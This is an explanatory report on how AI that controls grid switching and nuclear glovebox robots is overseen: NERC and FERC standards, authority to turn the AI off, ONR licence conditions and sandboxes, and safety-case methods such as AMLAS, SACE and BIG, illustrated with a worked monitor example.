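A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in one area from a control room. A reliability coordinator watches a wider region and can direct the transmission operators in it. Both work under standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC's authority comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act, as it explained in comments to the Energy Department on AI. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards, and violations can cost more than $1 million a day.

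| Job | Who does it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the AI recommends safe switching | Developer and transmission operator | Advice |
| Check that new software doesn't weaken cybersecurity | Transmission operator | Binding for the more important control systems |
| Monitor the grid | Transmission operator and reliability coordinator | Binding, with an assessment at least every 30 minutes |
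| Monitor the AI for errors and declining accuracy | Transmission operator | Advice |
| Correct dangerous switching | Transmission operator, or the reliability coordinator by instruction | Binding duty to keep the grid reliable |
| Order the AI off | Transmission operator's management, or shift staff if it authorises them | No specific rule |

Before putting the AI into use, the transmission operator could test it by replaying past emergencies in the simulator it uses to train staff, including some where the right response was to leave the lines alone. No binding standard specifically requires this. The compulsory cybersecurity check could show that the new software hasn't given attackers a way in, but miss its tendency to open line A.

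Once the AI is running, only the staff on shift can override it within seconds. NERC requires them to hold a certificate. If the AI only recommends switching, they can prevent it by declining. If the AI carries out the switching itself, the breakers open in about a tenth of a second, so the staff can only block the next command or try to undo the last one.

Operators may not be able to undo an AI's action. In September 2011, a technician's switching error disconnected a major line in Arizona. FERC and NERC found that operators expected to reconnect it quickly, but the voltages at its two ends had moved too far out of step. About 2.7 million customers lost power within eleven minutes. Operators would have the same difficulty reconnecting the line if an AI had opened it.

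Protective relays act faster than people. They automatically disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit or, in some cases, a dangerous overload, and like a trip in a chemical plant, they work whatever the AI does. However, each relay mainly protects its own piece of the grid. If line B fails in the example, line C's relay may disconnect line C to protect it, and the two regions then lose their last connection. Separate safeguards on each line can therefore spread the effects of a bad switching decision instead of containing them, which is a strong reason to check the command before the breakers move.

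The reliability coordinator would normally intervene by phone, which takes minutes. The transmission operator must obey the coordinator's instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC defines such an instruction as a command to change or preserve the state of grid equipment, so the coordinator can clearly order line A back into service, but whether it can order the software off is less clear. It could get nearly the same result by telling the transmission operator to do no further switching without its approval.

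FERC can enforce the standards, but far too slowly to help during an emergency. CISA can't order a private utility to stop using an AI system. Even in the EU, the coming duty to suspend a risky system will fall on the utility itself.

### NERC's work on AI is mostly about data centres

NERC's recent compulsory measures apply to AI as a customer of the grid. Large data centres can suddenly reduce their demand, which disturbs the balance between supply and consumption. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026), from one of NERC's regional bodies, describes an alert with seven actions for grid companies, issued after NERC saw such drops and swings within seconds. Patel's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that in July FERC ordered compulsory standards for computing loads. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*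 (2026) reports that NERC sent FERC its latest proposals in November.

There appears to be no comparable standard for AI that helps to run a control room. In a March 2026 talk, Texas RE (2026), another regional body, described AI as applied statistics that "supports human decisions". That description fits an AI that recommends switching, but not one that opens the breakers itself. The existing standards assume that certified staff make the decisions.

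### No known accident, and little reporting

There is no publicly documented case of a learned model causing an injury or a blackout while controlling a utility's equipment. This is mildly reassuring at best. Many utilities use AI for work such as inspections, outage prediction and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*), so there may have been few chances for such an accident. An investigator could also miss the AI's part in an outage if the utility had kept no record of what the AI recommended.

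The closest precedent involves ordinary software. On 14 August 2003, an Ohio utility's alarm system failed, and its operators didn't notice for more than an hour. Several power lines failed in that time, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An AI that silently stops giving warnings could mislead operators in the same way, particularly if they had come to rely on it.

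New York has begun to collect some of the missing information. In September 2026, the state's regulator started auditing how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). It will also require utilities to report their AI use twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). These duties are binding, but they only require reporting, so a utility could comply while using an untested switching model, as long as it reported the model.

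### The case for and against voluntary guidance

Agencies can publish advice quickly. DHS finished its framework about a year after the executive order. At the time, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*, there was "no comprehensive regulation" of AI in American infrastructure. Advice is also easier to revise when a new kind of model appears.

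A dam, a gas network and a sewage works have different safe states, and many sites run equipment that is decades old. A single rule requiring manual control within a minute could be too strict for a reservoir and much too lenient for a power line. Mayorkas said companies' involvement had made the DHS framework practical. Morrison Foerster expects that the framework's recommendations may become industry standards even without government pressure, since companies can adopt them directly.

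Binding standards can also be drafted quickly, which weakens the argument that voluntary guidance is faster. NERC sent FERC proposals on computing loads four months after FERC ordered standards for them, although the proposals bind no one until FERC approves them. A month after the framework appeared, GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), a report by the federal audit office, found gaps in the department's instructions for assessing AI risks.

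The main objection to voluntary guidance is that it depends on companies cooperating even when they have reasons not to. A developer can refuse to let a utility examine its model. No inspector checks whether the utility has tested the fallback, and neither the developer nor the utility faces a penalty for skipping the work. CISA and its partners state that every action under their guidance is voluntary.

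The grid's history supports this objection. NERC's standards were voluntary in 2003, and the official inquiry found that the Ohio utility had violated several of them before that year's blackout. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make such standards compulsory, and the first compulsory standards took effect in 2007.

Rules can be compulsory without prescribing how each site uses AI. NERC could require a transmission operator to test any AI that can disconnect a power line, check its commands with independent software, keep a log and give the staff on shift authority to turn it off. The operator could choose its own methods, and NERC's auditors could ask for the results. NERC's authority covers the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, so it would not normally extend to the AI's developer. The operator would still have to obtain the developer's test results by contract, but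 it could point to a rule against using the model without them.

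## Robots at British nuclear sites: a safety case and a regulator that can withhold permission

A company that wants to put a robot into a British nuclear plant has to argue in writing that the work will be safe, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can refuse to let the work start. ONR licenses the company that runs each site, and every licence has 36 standard conditions. The licensee remains responsible for safety even if it buys the robot from one firm and the AI from another.

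### Refusing permission and ordering a stop

Five of the conditions matter most for a robot.

| Licence condition | What the licensee must do | What ONR can do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Write safety cases and have them assessed | Demand the documents |
| 22 | Control any change or experiment on existing plant that may affect safety | Require its consent before the work starts or moves to the next stage, and order a halt |
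| 24 | Carry out work that may affect safety by written instructions | Demand the instructions |
| 31 | Shut down a plant, operation or process when ONR tells it to | Set the deadline, and refuse a restart |
| 35 | Plan the decommissioning of old plant | Require its consent for each stage, and order a halt |

Putting a robot into an existing plant usually counts as a change under condition 22. The licensee might split the work into trials with harmless material, trials with radioactive material and normal use, and ONR could require its consent before each stage. If the safety case is weak, ONR can withhold consent, which prevents the robot from starting that stage.

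ONR doesn't examine every change. The licensee grades each one by its importance to safety and approves the minor ones itself. Inspectors can check the grading, but if the licensee grades a robot too low, the robot could start work before anyone at ONR has read its safety case. Inspectors can also issue a prohibition notice, which bans an activity that risks serious injury. None of these powers would stop a moving robot arm in time to prevent an injury, so the site still needs its own emergency stops and separate safeguards.

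British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the licensee. The main goal is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) argues that such a system can accommodate AI more easily than detailed rules, which take time to mature. But the system gives licensees little to copy, because good practice for AI in nuclear plants is still emerging.

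### People still steer the robots at Sellafield

Much of the interest in robots comes from the clean-up of Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England. Technicians there handle radioactive material in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with long gloves built into the walls. A torn glove or a broken wall can release contamination.

The British government's news article *Robo world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean-up* describes a robot that fits into an existing glovebox. Engineers used it for precise tasks in two gloveboxes at Sellafield without breaching the containment. They controlled it remotely, so no learned model chose its movements.

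Software from RAICo, a British collaboration on nuclear robotics, takes over a little more of the operator's work. According to SecurityBrief UK, it works out what the operator probably intends and adjusts commands before they reach the robot arm. For example, it can stop the arm from moving too close to a wall or dropping an item at the wrong moment. A safety case would also have to cover the risk that the software changes a correct command.

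RAICo also funds a more autonomous robot. Researchers at the University of York have studied how an arm in a contaminated glovebox could safely use reinforcement learning. The university's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) reports that they demonstrated this work to regulators and industry in January 2025. The demonstration did not involve routine work with nuclear material. ONR notes few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations anywhere, particularly in support of safety.

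### A trial safety case for a robotic glovebox

ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes a 2023 exercise that considered such a robot before anyone applied to use one. The Environment Agency regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies discuss a realistic proposal with no permission at stake. The participants worked from a mock safety case by Adelard, a safety consultancy, and did not test a robot.

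The robot was a pair of arms that would process highly radioactive material, a job technicians do by hand. In one mode, a person would steer the arms while the AI pushed back through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the AI would do the task itself while a person supervised remotely.

The participants concluded that nobody could yet quantify the AI's reliability, and that trying to do so might encourage the wrong behaviour. They noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had failed. If an AI error could have serious consequences, the safety case should assume the error will happen by setting the AI's probability of failure to 1. Other parts of the system then have to provide all the protection.

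The most important change for the autonomous mode was therefore to make the box's walls able to withstand the greatest force the arms could exert in any fault. Using weaker arms was another option. The participants also wanted conventional software to check each movement, and an automatic safe state to give the operator time to decide what to do next. They recommended locking the model so that it can't learn in use, and thought continuous learning was unlikely to be justifiable in any safety role.

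Much of the evidence for a real safety case was missing. At the first workshop, participants listed what they would need, including the ways the arms could fail, the force the glovebox could withstand and whether a safe state existed. Someone noted that data from real glovebox tests "might" be available. Participants also found a possible gap in good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI systems. Tests at the robot maker's factory might not be enough, because lighting and temperature on site can change how the model performs.

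A second sandbox, which ended in March 2026, examined AI that inspects X-ray images of welds and AI that helps characterise and sort nuclear waste. In one waste application, a model picks out particular items and a conventional gamma detector then checks their radioactivity. ONR reports that the model finds about 80% of the items, whereas the existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong category. The detector could correct some of the model's mistakes, but it can't find the items the model missed if it checks only those the model picked out.

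ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals in the second sandbox would conflict with existing regulation. However, ONR (2026) stresses that the findings are not a formal position and that an independent team will decide whether to approve real systems. This separation matters because regulators who have helped develop an idea may find it harder to reject.

### Three ways to argue that an unreliable part is acceptable

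ONR also commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which concludes that an AI component can't currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software. Testing covers only a tiny share of the possible camera images, and a model that handles two similar images correctly may still fail on one in between. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour on images unrelated to the error the developer wanted to fix.

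Adelard sees three arguments that a licensee could still make, and they can be combined:

| Argument | Example in a glovebox |
|---|---|
| The plant can tolerate any output from the AI | The arm is too weak to break the wall |
| Something else prevents the harm | A separate monitor stops the arm before it reaches the wall |
| The AI removes a larger risk than it adds | Technicians no longer put their hands into the box |

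The first argument is the easiest to prove, but it isn't enough by itself. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be safe if every possible output were harmless. Under ALARP, the licensee still has to show why AI is better than a conventional controller.

The third argument requires a comparison with the people who do the job now. If technicians tear a glove once in five years, the licensee needs to estimate how often the robot would cause a similar release. A new robot may have no operating record on which to base that estimate. The study therefore recommends working out how to justify AI with limited control, such as over a single valve, before attempting full autonomy.

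### What AMLAS, SACE and BIG each cover

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, now part of Sellafield. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York trace how safety cases spread to offshore oil, railways and, after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, high-rise housing. The university has developed three methods for applying safety cases to AI.

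AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the learned component. Its users state the model's safety requirements, then argue that the training data suit the task, that the model meets the requirements in tests, and that it will continue to meet them in the finished system. The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For a model that recognises tools in a glovebox, even a million training images could be incomplete if none shows a tool covered in dust.

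SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole robot in its surroundings. The person writing the safety case defines where and how the robot will work, identifies the situations in which it could cause harm, and derives safety requirements from them. Some of these requirements become the starting point for AMLAS. SACE also requires an argument about what happens if the robot leaves its intended conditions, for example when a lamp fails. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) applies SACE to a planned AI glovebox.

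BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) joins these arguments under an ethical one, whose top claim concerns whether the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. In the glovebox, technicians would receive less radiation, but the staff who repair a contaminated arm might receive more. An engineer could reduce the total dose while shifting risk to the repair crew, so someone has to justify that choice or change it.

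### From "does not collide" to a box of unknown objects

Suppose a robot arm sorts old waste inside a glovebox. A learned model uses camera images to estimate the length of whatever the gripper is holding, and a planner keeps the item's estimated tip at least 50 mm from the wall. A monitor with no AI calculates the gripper's position from sensors in the joints. It assumes the item sticks out 100 mm and stops the arm when the calculated gap to the wall falls to 30 mm. The table shows one branch of the safety case.

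| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not collide with the containment wall | The claims below | The planner and the monitor might fail together |
| The training data cover what the arm will pick up (AMLAS) | Photographs of 300 kinds of item, taken in the site's own lighting | The box may hold things nobody listed |
| The model does not underestimate length by more than 40 mm (AMLAS) | 3,000 test grasps without such an error | Real items may differ from the test items |
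| The monitor stops the arm in time (SACE) | Measured stopping distance of 15 mm | Weakest link: some items may stick out more than 100 mm |

By the 3/n rule, the 3,000 successful grasps put the rate of large errors below about one in 1,000. An arm that handles 200 items a day could still make up to one large error every five days. Most would be harmless because the arm would not be near a wall, but the test can't support the top claim by itself.

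The monitor looks much stronger. At 0.1 metres a second, the arm travels 10 mm while the monitor reacts and another 5 mm while braking. It stops 15 mm from the wall, which leaves a margin for measurement errors.

Suppose the arm picks up a clear plastic tube that sticks out 160 mm. The model was trained on few clear objects and estimates 100 mm. The planner calculates that it can move the tip to within 50 mm of the wall, but the real tip is 60 mm further out than estimated and hits the wall first. At that moment the monitor still calculates a gap of 60 mm, so it hasn't reacted. The tube causes both the model and the monitor to fail, even though they share no software or sensors.

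The evidence for the 100 mm assumption is a list of the box's contents, and that list may be decades old. The sandbox participants named uncertain inventories as a challenge. York's method covers such doubts with assurance claim points, where the author must justify confidence in a particular step. Here, a reviewer should ask who wrote the list and whether anyone has checked it.

The licensee could set the monitor for the longest object that fits in the box, but the arm would lose much of its working space. A fixed gauge that long items can't pass would leave it more room. The sandbox's remedy, a stronger wall, replaces the top claim with an easier one, that the robot may hit the wall but can't break it. Engineers can test this without knowing how often the model makes mistakes, by pressing the arm, with the sharpest tool it might hold, against a sample of the wall.

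The safety case also has to remain true while the robot is in use. The licensee could log how often the monitor stops the arm and compare the model's estimates with the gauge readings. If the monitor stops the arm once a month in the first year and once a day in the second, the model or the waste has probably changed. The licensee should then suspend the task and review the safety case.

### Who writes each part when three firms are involved

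Hawkins and McDermid (2026), in *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, a briefing from York and Cambridge, propose BIG for ordinary industry. Their examples include autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots. A factory may have no equivalent of the nuclear licensee, so the firms need to agree on the division themselves. For a vehicle that carries parts between workshops, it could look like this:

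| Part of the case | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects people well enough (AMLAS) | Developer | Integrator, with its own images from the factory |
| The vehicle stops before it reaches anyone (SACE) | Integrator | Employer, with an outside safety engineer |
| The benefits and risks are fairly distributed (ethics) | Employer | Workers' representatives |
| The case still holds after an update | Employer, using information from the developer | Integrator or outside engineer |

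The greatest danger is a gap between two parts of the safety case. The developer might show that its model detects people in daylight, and the integrator might show that the vehicle stops whenever the model detects someone. Even if both are right, the vehicle could still hit a worker in a dark loading bay. One firm therefore has to be responsible for the whole case and check that the evidence in each part supports the assumptions made in the next. The employer is in the best position to do this because it knows about the loading bay, but it may have to hire experts.

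A humanoid adds two difficulties. Its developer may build on a general-purpose AI model from another company. BIG covers that model in a separate argument, which the robot's own safety case can refer to. The employer may also give the robot a new job. A safety case for carrying baskets behind a barrier does not cover emptying a machine next to a worker, where the robot could fall on someone. Participants in ONR's second sandbox likewise concluded that AI needs to be reassessed when it moves to another use, though lessons from the first use can speed up the reassessment.

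The checks depend on access to evidence, but ONR warns that suppliers may treat data and test results as intellectual property. A licensee pressing a supplier for this evidence can point to ONR's power to refuse permission, but a factory owner has no similar leverage unless the product needs a notified body's assessment.

### Cases written to persuade

Critics object that a licensee writing a safety case starts with the conclusion. It wants to use the robot, so it looks for evidence that the robot is safe and may overlook evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The case missed the fire hazard, and in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that work on the safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft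 was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

Habli and colleagues accept that safety cases can degenerate into paperwork, that there is little robust evidence they work, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. They reply that a safety case should be a way of managing risk throughout a system's life, not just a document. That is a fair description of good practice, but it doesn't help a regulator recognise a safety case that falls short of it.

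Independent challenge is a better answer, and British nuclear sites have several forms of it. Licence condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee with at least one member who is independent of the licensee's operations. The regulator, ONR, also has its own specialists. For computer-based safety systems, Adelard describes an established rule that the licensee must show both that the developers worked to a high standard and that an independent assessment supports the result.

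But reviewers often rely on the author's evidence. If ONR receives a report of 3,000 successful grasps, it can check the arithmetic but not whether the developer discarded an earlier, worse test. Developers' published benchmark scores raise the same problem. Independent reviewers can also fail. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case had not properly checked the work.

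A reviewer of the glovebox should therefore produce new evidence. An outside engineer could bring 50 objects that the developer has never seen, including clear plastic tubes, and watch the arm handle them in a dummy box. This would take a few days and might expose the weakest point in the safety case faster than rereading the report. It would also help to pay someone to argue in writing that the robot will break the wall, and to require the licensee to respond.

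Independent assessors may be hard to find. ONR says the nuclear sector has limited skills for judging AI products. Adelard wrote the mock safety case for the first sandbox with industry funding, and later wrote the study for the regulator. This suggests that the pool of specialists is small, though it doesn't show bias.

### Cost and small firms

The second sandbox involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, took seven months and did not approve anything. A robot maker with a dozen employees could hardly repeat that effort for each customer. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blames high costs and delays in the nuclear sector partly on risk aversion and on putting process before outcome. The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026.

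Supporters reply that the effort put into a safety case should match the danger. Habli and colleagues expect more detail when a system is more critical, new or uncertain, so a weak robot arm in a strong enclosure could have a short safety case. A developer could also write the AMLAS part of the case once for several customers, provided each customer tests the model at its own site. Hawkins and McDermid argue that safety assurance is a foundation for adopting robots rather than a barrier to it.

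Their argument is convincing for large nuclear projects. The public body that owns Sellafield estimates that autonomous waste sorting could save more than £400 million, which would pay for a very thorough safety case. The argument is less convincing for a small factory that buys one robot and already has a laser scanner to protect its workers. A short case explaining why the scanner is sufficient should be enough. If the factory wants to remove the scanner and rely on the learned model, it needs a safety case much closer to the nuclear one, and a reviewer with the authority to reject it.
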